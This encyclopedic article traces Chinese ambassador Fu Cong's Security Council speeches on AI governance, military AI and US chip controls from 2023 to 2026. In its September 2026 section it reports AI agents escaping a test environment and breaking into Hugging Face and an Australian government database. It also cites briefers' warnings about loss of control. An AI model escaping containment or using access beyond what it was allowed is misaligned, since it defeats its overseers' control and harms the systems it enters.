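# Fu Cong's statements on artificial intelligence in the UN Security Council

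## The Security Council, Fu Cong and China's position before he spoke

Fu Cong has represented China at the United Nations in New York since April 2024. He has set out his government's position on artificial intelligence (AI) at four meetings of the UN Security Council, two in late 2024 and two in the autumn of 2026. Across them, he has argued that AI carries serious risks, that people must keep control of it, that no state should use it to dominate others, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing it.

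### What the Council can do about AI

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and hold a veto.

The easiest thing for the Council to do about AI is to hold a meeting. *The UN Security Council Handbook*, a guide from the independent organisation Security Council Report, explains that the presidency passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order, and that the president usually adds a few events on subjects it cares about after consulting the other members. An AI meeting therefore mostly reflects one government's wish to have one. A presidential statement is harder because all fifteen members have to accept the wording, and states do not normally treat it as binding. A resolution is the only one of the three that can impose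 legal duties on every UN member, but it needs nine votes and no veto, so either the United States or China could block one on AI.

Before 2023 the Council had dealt with new technology mainly as equipment for peacekeepers. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a resolution of March 2020 and a presidential statement of May 2021 on that subject. China held the Council presidency that month and also hosted an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies, a discussion that does not count as a formal meeting of the Council.

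The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024) defines several formats for formal meetings. In a briefing, invited officials or experts report and Council members may then respond. In an open debate, UN members outside the Council may also ask to speak. Fu often speaks about the interests of developing countries, most of which can answer him only in an open debate. He spoke at a briefing in December 2024 and at an open debate in November 2026. The Council encourages speakers in both formats to finish within five minutes, which leaves little time to explain how a proposal would work.

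### Fu's career and whose words he speaks

Fu has spent much of his career on arms control. According to the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*, he served in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department from 1997 to 2004, rising from second secretary to deputy director-general. From 2014 to 2018 he was China's deputy representative to the UN in Geneva, where he worked mainly on disarmament. He then ran the arms control department until 2022, and China published its paper on military AI during that period, in 2021. He was next ambassador to the European Union, then moved to New York, where he presented his credentials to Secretary-General António Guterres on 16 April 2024, as Minlu Zhang (2024) reported in *New envoy reaffirms Beijing's support to UN*.

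With that background, Fu may well help shape what China says about weapons, but an ambassador in the Council speaks for a state, and the verbatim record prints the country's name beside the speaker's. The record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), its first on AI, shows the difference between two Chinese speakers. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who attended as an expert, offered his "personal view", while Zhang Jun, Fu's predecessor as ambassador, spoke of what "China" supports and opposes.

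The Foreign Ministry also publishes Fu's remarks on its website, including a short speech on AI training for developing countries, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026). It is not publicly known who drafts these texts or how much Fu changes them. Their vocabulary is better evidence that they are government text, because much of it was in use before he arrived. Nine months before Fu took over, Zhang had already spoken to the Council about technological hegemony, exclusive clubs and a coordinating role for the UN.

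### The first meeting, July 2023

Britain called that first meeting for 18 July 2023, during its month as Council president, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward (2023), explained the reasons in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. She wrote that AI might help the UN monitor ceasefires or predict where refugees would flee, but might also help people design weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks or spread convincing fakes. She suggested only that Council members could give experts a platform, affirm the need for cooperation, and take account of AI when they wrote mandates and resolutions. Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) anticipated no outcome, and the meeting closed without one after two hours of speeches.

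In his briefing, Guterres backed a new UN body for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model, and a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments needed ways to test AI and should not leave it to a few firms. Yi Zeng suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI.

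Zhang then gave what he called "preliminary observations". There were five, and China Daily, a state newspaper, presented them afterwards as China's "five principles for AI governance":

- **Ethics first.** AI should serve people, and states should build up norms and laws for it, each in line with its own national conditions.
- **Safety and controllability.** Risks beyond human control must not arise, "autonomous machine killing" must not occur, and people must be able to halt a system at critical moments.
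- **Fairness.** Developing countries should have equal access to AI and a larger say in decisions about it.
- **Openness.** Countries should exchange research freely and avoid exclusive clubs and "decoupling", the cutting of technological ties.
- **Peaceful use.** States should not use AI to seek military hegemony or to undermine another country's sovereignty.

Under the first heading, Zhang made the remark that reached the newspapers. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* quoted him as wanting to keep AI from becoming a "runaway horse". The UN's interpreters and China's translators worded this slightly differently, but the more important differences between their English versions are elsewhere in the speech. People need a "pause button" in the UN record and a "stop button" in China's text, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the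 UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). In the UN record, Zhang accuses "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony by forming small clubs and obstructing the progress of others, where China's text has "a certain developed country". Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, which may explain the difference, but a reader of the UN record alone would miss how narrowly China aimed the charge. Zhang named no country, though the description fits the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China the previous October.

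Zhang supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN as a whole in governing AI, with all countries looking for guiding principles together. He gave the Council a smaller role, in which it could study how AI affects conflicts and add to the UN's tools for keeping peace. He did not mention Zeng's working group. On the new UN body, he said only that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, though he recalled that China had said in February 2023 that it was willing to promote an international mechanism open to everyone.

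The American deputy ambassador, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke directly after Zhang. Like Zhang, he named no country when he warned that no state should use AI "to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". But he was describing governments that mistreat their own people, whereas Zhang had described governments that hold back other countries. As remedies, DeLaurentis pointed to voluntary guidelines for American companies and asked states to endorse an American declaration on military AI, under which a human chain of command would stay accountable for its use. He also wanted the Council to keep discussing when and how to act against governments or armed groups that misuse AI, which Zhang had not proposed.

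Some members doubted that the Council should discuss AI. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and preferred specialised forums. Brazil's ambassador thought the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members sit, was better suited to a long discussion, and Ghana's ambassador did not want the Council to be the only body dealing with the subject. China's position in July 2023 lay between these views and Britain's. Zhang raised no objection to the meeting and claimed some credit for the topic, citing China's informal session of 2021, but he looked to the wider UN to set the rules.

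### The Chinese documents behind the speeches

Three months later China put most of these points into a document. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme, as recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China then sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), and the UN gave it a document number. Any member state can have a text circulated this way, so the number does not mean that other states agreed to it.

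The full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) is short, and much of it restates Zhang's speech. China asks states to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and not to use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. It says every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, and favours making AI available on open-source terms. It also proposes sorting AI systems by level of risk and testing them accordingly.

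Two passages bear directly on Fu's later speeches. In the first, which is in the paragraph on testing, China says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and that others can review, monitor and trace what it does. The only sentence on military AI is much weaker. There, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" but does not mention human control of weapons, although Zhang had told the Council in July that machines must not kill autonomously. In the second passage, China supports discussions within the UN framework on establishing an international body to govern AI. This goes slightly further than Zhang's speech, but China does not propose such a body or describe what powers it would have.

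The Initiative does not bind anyone, including China. Its wording is advisory ("suggest", "call on", "should"), and it sets no deadline and provides no way to check whether a state has complied.

The other text Fu draws on is resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. China wrote the draft, and Fu introduced it less than three months into the post, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The resolution followed an American one of 21 March, 78/265, in which the Assembly called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with protection for personal data and human rights. China co-sponsored the American text and the United States supported the Chinese one. Both passed by consensus and neither is binding, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US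 support on closing the gap*. Fu told reporters that the two were complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which China drafted, encourages richer states to share knowledge, train people, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology to poorer ones. The transfers are to be "on mutually agreed terms", so a government or company that owns the technology can refuse. The resolution commits no money, and it asks the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the difficulties that developing countries face.

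Fu has described the resolution somewhat more broadly than it is worded. He told reporters that China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the Assembly supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation and an "important role" in building AI capacity. By voting for help with training and infrastructure, states did not agree that the UN should be the main place to make rules for AI.

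The same day, Fu also used the Assembly's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI against the United States. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu called the proposal a sanction, said it did not foster an inclusive business environment, and asked Washington to lift it. The resolution is not binding, so the United States had broken no obligation, but Fu could now criticize US policy by citing a text that Washington had supported.

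China then set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal group of interested states that it co-chairs with Zambia. The United States and Morocco formed a separate group on AI for sustainable development. In May 2026 Fu reported that the Chinese-Zambian group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states attending. This is a small but concrete result, and easier to check than most of China's promises on AI at the UN. Fu gave no figures on how much the participants could do with the training afterwards.

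None of this covered military AI. Resolution 78/311 explicitly excluded it, and the American resolution likewise dealt with civilian uses. When reporters asked about this in July 2024, Fu said that states also needed to reduce the dangers of military AI, and that China broadly supported some countries' plan to propose a resolution on it. The Netherlands and South Korea led one that autumn in the Assembly's disarmament committee. China voted for it and Russia voted against.

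## The speeches of October and December 2024

Fu gave his first long statement on AI in the Council on 21 October 2024, six months after he took up his post. He had mentioned the subject there at least twice before. In a cybersecurity debate on 20 June, he offered the Global AI Governance Initiative as a possible blueprint for rules on cyberspace (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2024). On 16 July, in a debate on the world order that Russia had called, he listed AI governance beside reform of the international financial system as a way to help poorer countries catch up. In both speeches he complained that some countries were stretching the idea of national security to hold others back, a complaint he would soon apply to AI.

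### The October briefing on science

Switzerland held the Council presidency in October, and its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, chaired a briefing on how scientific advances might affect peace. Members discussed AI along with other topics, including quantum computing and synthetic biology, and two researchers from Lausanne described implants that let paralysed patients walk, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9753rd meeting* (2024).

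Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, gave the starkest warning, about artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn and apply knowledge across many fields much as people do. He said people might lose the ability to restrain such a system once it became more intelligent than they are, and might fail to keep its goals in line with human values. He added that many experts saw loss of control as a "concrete and plausible risk".

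Fu called the briefings inspiring but did not address this warning. His own examples were all of people misusing technology. He said that criminals and terrorists recruit and raise money online, that deepfakes (convincing fabricated images or recordings) spread disinformation and divide communities, and that cyberattacks and cyberespionage harm many countries. He then said that the conflicts in Gaza and Lebanon had shown the destruction and civilian deaths caused by "AI-driven algorithms and remote manipulation". He did not name Israel. "Remote manipulation" probably referred to the explosion of thousands of pagers and radios across Lebanon that September, an attack that did not depend on AI.

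Fu went on to call technology "a double-edged sword" and said states had to balance development and security, encouraging innovation while managing its risks. In practice he treated development as part of security, arguing that countries that lack technology "can easily become weak links in global security" and that helping them catch up makes everyone safer. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where a poorly defended network can give attackers a way into others. This argument also meant that Fu could answer a question about threats by describing China's plans for training and infrastructure abroad.

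Fu said that AI "must be kept under human control at all times" and that states must prevent machines from killing autonomously.

He spent much of the remaining speech on other countries' trade restrictions. He said "individual countries" were using risk as an excuse to "unscrupulously strangle" foreign technology companies, when their real aim was to protect a monopoly and contain others' development. In the UN record, he criticises "small gardens and high walls". The English text that China released has "small yard and high fence", which makes the target easier to recognise, because Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had used that phrase for the American policy of guarding a narrow set of technologies very strictly. Fu disputed that the restrictions were narrow, saying that the small yard had become a large one with an iron curtain around it.

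Fu then said that such divisions would harm peace more than the risks of technology itself. His only support was a warning from Secretary-General Guterres about a world split into two markets with two sets of rules. That warning is a reason to worry about division, but it does not show that division is the greater danger, and Fu did not compare division with the loss of control that Geiss had just described.

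Later in the meeting, the American representative, Dorothy Shea, said authoritarian governments were using technology to censor, watch and repress their own people. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, thought it premature for the Council to get ahead of talks already under way elsewhere in the UN. Fu, by contrast, welcomed the Council's attention to technology and supported bringing the subject into its work gradually.

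That day the Council also adopted the *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), S/PRST/2024/6, which Switzerland had drafted. In it, the members commit to taking scientific advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate". The statement does not mention AI. The members also call for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for scientific cooperation, which is very close to China's wording. But the same sentence ends with "research integrity and security", and governments that restrict scientific exchange usually give security as their reason. China and the United States could both accept the sentence without changing their policies.

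### The December meeting and the risks Fu named

The United States held the Council presidency in December and devoted a briefing to AI on the 19th. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, a month before the Biden administration left office. Security Council Report listed the questions that the United States had circulated in advance, including how to avoid a "patchwork" of governance that might hamper innovation and keep the benefits of AI from developing countries.

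The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *9821st meeting* (2024), shows that Fu spoke eleventh of the fifteen members. He began by again describing AI as a double-edged sword that could improve government and international security or threaten fairness, justice and peace. He said states should therefore ensure that it was "genuinely safe, reliable, fair and under control". He went on to mention hacking, data fraud, miscalculation between states, an arms race and the spread of military AI. He no longer mentioned deepfakes, Gaza or Lebanon, although Slovenia's representative cited reports that AI was helping to pick targets in Gaza.

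Fu did not mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or human extinction. His phrase "under control" could cover a system that escapes its makers, but he did not say he meant this. Other speakers had already raised that risk, including South Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joonkook, who said that future threats could come from "AI being out of human control" as well as from people abusing it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk" and expected that future superintelligent systems would obey people and stay within guardrails. He also told the Council that existing systems could not really reason or plan, a judgement that later progress has made out of date. Fu thanked LeCun for his briefing and took no side.

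### China's record and the claim to be first

Fu next described what China had done about AI. At home, it had recognised the technology's benefits and risks in a 2017 national plan, published a code of ethics in 2021 and, he said, issued "the world's first ever legislative document on generative AI" (AI that produces text, images and other content) in 2023. Abroad, it had proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on capacity-building and agreed with the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, to set up an AI study group.

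The document is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued them jointly with six other government bodies. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory developing a model until it offers the model to the public. Providers must train their models on lawfully obtained data, protect users' personal information and label generated images and video. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator.

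Fu's claim broadly holds if "legislative document" includes rules made by government departments. China's legislature did not pass the measures, but companies have to obey them, and no other country then had binding national rules written specifically for generative AI. The European Union proposed its much broader AI Act in 2021, but the Act did not enter into force until August 2024. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, already covered deepfakes and some computer-generated text.

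Many of the requirements in China's 2023 measures concern what the public may read and see, and Fu did not mention the political ones to the Council. Blinken had warned earlier in the meeting that "repressive regimes" were using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents. He named no country, and Fu did not respond. Fu's silence on surveillance was typical of Chinese diplomats at the UN. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, examined 794 of their speeches from 2024 and 2025 and found that they left out surveillance, data governance and the enforcement of rules. The researchers argue that these omissions let China promote global norms while remaining free to act as it chooses at home.

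### The military passage

On military AI, Fu started from the position paper that China had submitted to arms control talks in 2021. He repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative's call for prudence. To help prevent misunderstandings and an arms race, he asked states to weigh the consequences of using AI in war and respect one another's security concerns. He also recalled, as Blinken had, that Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed the previous month that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

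His language on other weapons was weaker than in October, and he dropped the sentence about machines killing autonomously. He said that states must keep improving the safety, reliability and "controllability" of the technology so that it stays under human control. An army could accept that goal and still field weapons that choose their own targets, if it thought them controllable enough. Guterres, by contrast, had opened the meeting by warning that AI was eroding human control over the use of force. He repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026 and said that no country should rely on AI to select or engage targets autonomously. Fu called Guterres's statement important but did not say whether China agreed with the ban or the deadline. He closed the passage by saying that states should not let fear "paralyse our progress".

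### Guidelines and governance measures

Fu then made three proposals. He first asked for clear guidelines that would give security and development equal weight. They would require states to respect the UN Charter and humanitarian law, protect human dignity and human rights, and not use AI for "waging wars and pursuing hegemony". He did not say who should write them or whether they should be binding. Blinken had been more specific, saying the Council should help "set, update and eventually enforce" international norms on AI, but he did not explain how it would enforce them.

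Under the second proposal, on governance measures, states would test AI systems and sort them by risk, as the Initiative had already suggested. They would also pass the necessary laws and train the people who work with AI. The proposal resembled what Blinken said the United States was already doing. He described a code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, that recommends safety testing. He also mentioned the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched a month earlier, in which researchers from several countries were developing shared tests. The two governments agreed that developers should test AI. But China belonged to neither the G7 nor the network, and Fu wanted rules to come from a process open to every country.

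Fu presented his proposals as good for developing countries, and those on the Council shared his concern about a widening technology gap. Some also asked for things he had not offered. Algeria wanted a binding framework against the misuse of military AI, and Mozambique and Ecuador called for legally binding rules on AI in war. Guyana and Sierra Leone supported a global fund to help poorer countries. Sierra Leone's representative, Michael Imran Kanu, also worried about governments using AI for surveillance and social control.

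### "Small cliques" and the American chip controls

The third proposal, on cooperation, contained the most quoted line of the speech: AI "is not a cake to be divided among a small group of people". The UN's press summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, quoted it, and China Daily put it in the headline. Fu added that China firmly opposed "small cliques that target certain countries" and "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences". The Chinese phrase for "small cliques" is also translated as "small circles", as in the China Daily report, *China's envoy*, by Minlu Zhang (2024).

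Fu mentioned no particular barrier, though the most important ones for China were the American controls on advanced chips. With Blinken in the chair, he also did not criticise the United States by name. Nebenzia had been much blunter, complaining that Washington had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies the week before and asking members how they liked "that type of fair and inclusive environment".

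Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China the most powerful of these chips, or equipment for making advanced chips, and it generally refused to grant the licences. A year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits. On 2 December 2024, seventeen days before Fu spoke, it added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need and on more types of chipmaking equipment. It also placed 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese, on a list of buyers that need a licence.

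Washington's stated reasons were that advanced chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and build better autonomous weapons. It added that China could use the chips for surveillance that violates human rights.

China rejected these reasons. It had filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and it accused Washington of abusing the idea of national security to hold back a competitor. On 3 December 2024 China retaliated, citing national security, by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and ammunition. Two weeks later Fu told the Council, without mentioning the ban, that decoupling disrupted "the stability of global production and supply chains".

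Ideology does not explain the chip controls very well. In 2023 Washington also required licences for chips going to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both American partners, partly out of concern that the chips might be passed on to China. Ideology is more visible in some of the other groupings. The American computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who briefed the Council that morning, proposed an international research institute that would set global norms "rooted in democratic values". A government that is not a democracy could reasonably expect to have little say in such an institute.

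Fu's October accusation that Washington wanted to contain China's development is better supported. Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The controls also applied to nearly all Chinese buyers, including civilian ones, because American officials did not trust China to keep civilian and military uses separate. But Fu went too far when he called such measures unrelated to national security. The same chips can run a commercial chatbot or help design a weapon, and a government can want to protect both its security and its economic lead.

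Washington has changed the rules several times since. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a plan to limit chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the company's best. It now reviews applications case by case, with conditions that include outside testing and a cap on volume. The new rule left the ban on Nvidia's best chips in place. President Trump had also said the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds, which made the controls look more like something Washington would bargain over than a fixed limit based on security or ideology.

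Chinese diplomats quarrel like this less often in their speeches on AI than Fu's two speeches might suggest. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło counted 165 passages in which Chinese diplomats linked AI with development and only seven in which they linked it with hegemony or the West. The count may miss some indirect criticism, since Fu usually refers to "a small number of countries" without naming them.

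### The UN as main channel

Fu ended by saying that the UN, as the most universal and representative organisation of governments, should become "the main channel for global AI governance". He called for states to carry out the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. In that agreement, they had promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, both outside the Security Council.

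Nebenzia concluded that the Council should not take up AI. He said it was not "the appropriate platform" because AI was a global issue and states had already planned other UN bodies to deal with it. He also thought it was too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI. China and Russia both opposed exclusive groups of countries and wanted the UN to have a coordinating role, and Nebenzia praised China's resolution on capacity-building. But Fu did not join Nebenzia's objection to the meeting. He proposed no specific task on AI for the Council, and said only that China would support "the relevant work of the United Nations".

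## The speech of September 2026 and the argument over who should govern AI

Fu gave his third speech on AI in the Council on 23 September 2026, twenty-one months after the American briefing. In between, the Council held an open debate on AI, where a more senior official spoke for China.

### The debate of September 2025 and the new UN bodies

South Korea called that debate for 24 September 2025, and its president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired it. Lee shared one of Fu's worries, warning that an extreme technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the iron curtain (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, automatic transcript).

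China sent Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), he said that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, so that it would be "for good and for all". He presented President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as the course to follow. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, as rejecting all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

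A month earlier, the General Assembly had created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess research on AI's capabilities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* traces both to a UN advisory group's report of September 2024, which took the UN's panels on climate change and atomic radiation as models. Neither can make binding rules, and both deal only with civilian AI.

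The day after the debate, Ma called their creation "a significant step forward" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members over continued American objections, and Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that AI would not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

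Some Council members wanted to keep AI on the Council's own agenda. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on the subject. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* judged that the statement allowed for more work on AI in the Council "without staking any governance claims". China did not join the statement, which does not commit the other eleven members.

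Meanwhile, Fu continued to promote AI for development. In May 2026 he told the group of states led by China and Zambia that AI governance "must keep pace with the times".

### What the Council heard in September 2026

France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a briefing during the General Assembly's busiest week. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

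Recent events had made that risk less hypothetical. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

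Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the three he named as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, and he wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify that states kept them. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He was also the most critical of alarm about AI and warned against science-fiction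 imagery and fear-based narratives.

No Chinese company briefed the Council, although Weilan Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, had cited Reuters as reporting that two Chinese developers would. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, name only Bengio and the three American executives as invited speakers.

### Free choice and open source

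The most detailed report of Fu's speech is Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). It reports that Fu said AI was now deeply embedded in the world's supply chains, and that every country had the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market. He objected to exclusive "small circles" and to forcing countries to pick sides. He said these practices slowed technical progress and hurt smaller countries, and that they endangered security because technical standards would split and systems would no longer work together.

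This is a better security argument than his unsupported claim in October 2024 that division was the greater danger. Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all just asked for shared ways to report AI incidents, and governments will struggle to warn one another if each defines an incident differently. But governments can agree on definitions without buying one another's products, so Fu's argument supports common safety standards more strongly than it supports open markets.

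Fu did not name a small circle, but Pax Silica fits the description. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners such as Japan and South Korea, and without China, to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power for AI. American export controls restrict choice more directly. China also limits choice through its security assessments of chatbots. This is consistent with Fu's speech because he described a right of countries, not of their citizens.

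Fu also called on countries to encourage open source. Anyone can download, run and modify an openly released AI model, so a poor country can use a capable system without relying on a foreign supplier who might cut it off. Encouraging open source would also help China's industry, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies release many of their best models this way. Delangue, whose platform distributes such models, similarly argued that open-source tools would keep control from concentrating in a few companies or countries.

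The main objection concerns misuse. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and a skilled user can train away the safeguards. Fu called for a crackdown on terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs who misuse AI, but he does not explain in any of the reports how governments could do this with models that anyone can download.

### Endogenous and derivative risks

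Fu asked countries to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", a phrase from Chinese policy. Eight days earlier, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had said that China took seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. That wording comes from the English version that Zhang quotes and is probably another translation of the same phrase.

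Endogenous risks arise within the technology, for example from flawed training data or a model whose decisions nobody can explain. Derivative risks follow from its use, such as job losses or growing dependence on chatbots for companionship. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of non-binding guidelines, sorts risks in roughly this way. The second version, from September 2025, has three groups: risks inherent in the technology, risks from using it, and wider effects on society that derive from its use. China published a third version, with an updated classification, on 14 September 2026.

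Loss of control does not fit neatly into either category. A system that pursues goals its makers did not intend has an internal fault, but the 2024 first version of the Framework listed the possibility of AI trying to seize control from people among the risks of use. Fu's phrase can therefore cover the danger that France had called the meeting to discuss. In Xinhua's account, however, he did not name that danger or mention the July break-in.

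His proposals were also less specific than the briefers'. "Emergency response" could include the incident notification system that Amodei wanted, but Fu did not say who would notify whom, or whether states could check each other's reports.

### Military AI and the "game" of the rich

On military AI, Fu repeated China's standard call for prudence and for avoiding miscalculation and an arms race. He then opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or for deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian facilities. The laws of war already forbid both, so he added no new limit, but he was more concrete than in his December 2024 speech. He also said that people must always keep the final power to decide. He is not reported to have mentioned the ban on autonomous weapons that Guterres wanted by the end of 2026.

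Fu called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a "game for rich countries and rich people". His 2024 line about the cake had concerned exclusive groups of countries, but "rich people" can also apply to the owners of AI companies. On this point he was close to some of the briefers. Bengio had listed concentration of power among his main threats, and Delangue had warned of an imbalance between a few companies and everyone else. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), in Pakistan's The News International, adds that China wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, a demand that Xinhua's report does not include.

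### Did Fu say "digital hegemony"?

The reports also differ over the harshest passage of the speech. Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), which credits the state broadcaster CCTV, reports Fu as saying that small circles turn technology into a political tool and serve the attempts of "individual major powers" to monopolise technological advantages and seek "digital hegemony". Xinhua's report omits all of this from the middle of the sentence, but the wording before and after the omission is almost identical.

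Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese business outlet, also credits CCTV but has the shorter wording, so the two versions do not divide neatly between the broadcaster and the news agency.

Fu very probably did use the phrase. The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, also quotes it, though it may have relied on the same broadcaster. A shortened report is also a more likely explanation than an invented accusation that fits his sentence so closely.

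The Chinese for "individual major powers" can mean one power or a few, an ambiguity also found in Zhang Jun's 2023 remark about developed countries. In December 2024 Fu only asked states not to pursue hegemony with AI, but in the longer version of the 2026 speech he said some powers were already doing so.

### How the other powers answered

Kratsios again spoke for the United States. In Shang and Tan's account, he said that rapid progress at the frontier of AI was no reason to pause. He accepted that governments should talk, but the Center on International Cooperation quotes him as warning that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and was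 "going to encourage it, not rein it in".

The US government is open to some cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing with allies how to coordinate against certain security threats. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) also reports that the White House hopes to shape global AI norms by keeping America's technological lead.

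This is close to what Fu calls seeking hegemony. American officials assume that whoever builds the best systems will, and should, have the most influence over how others use them. Fu says such a lead lets one country dictate to the rest. His accusation is strongest where Washington uses its lead to deny technology to others, as with chips, and much weaker where countries prefer American products, since that is the free choice Fu defends. China also wants to lead, and its 2017 national plan, which Fu praised to the Council in 2024, aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

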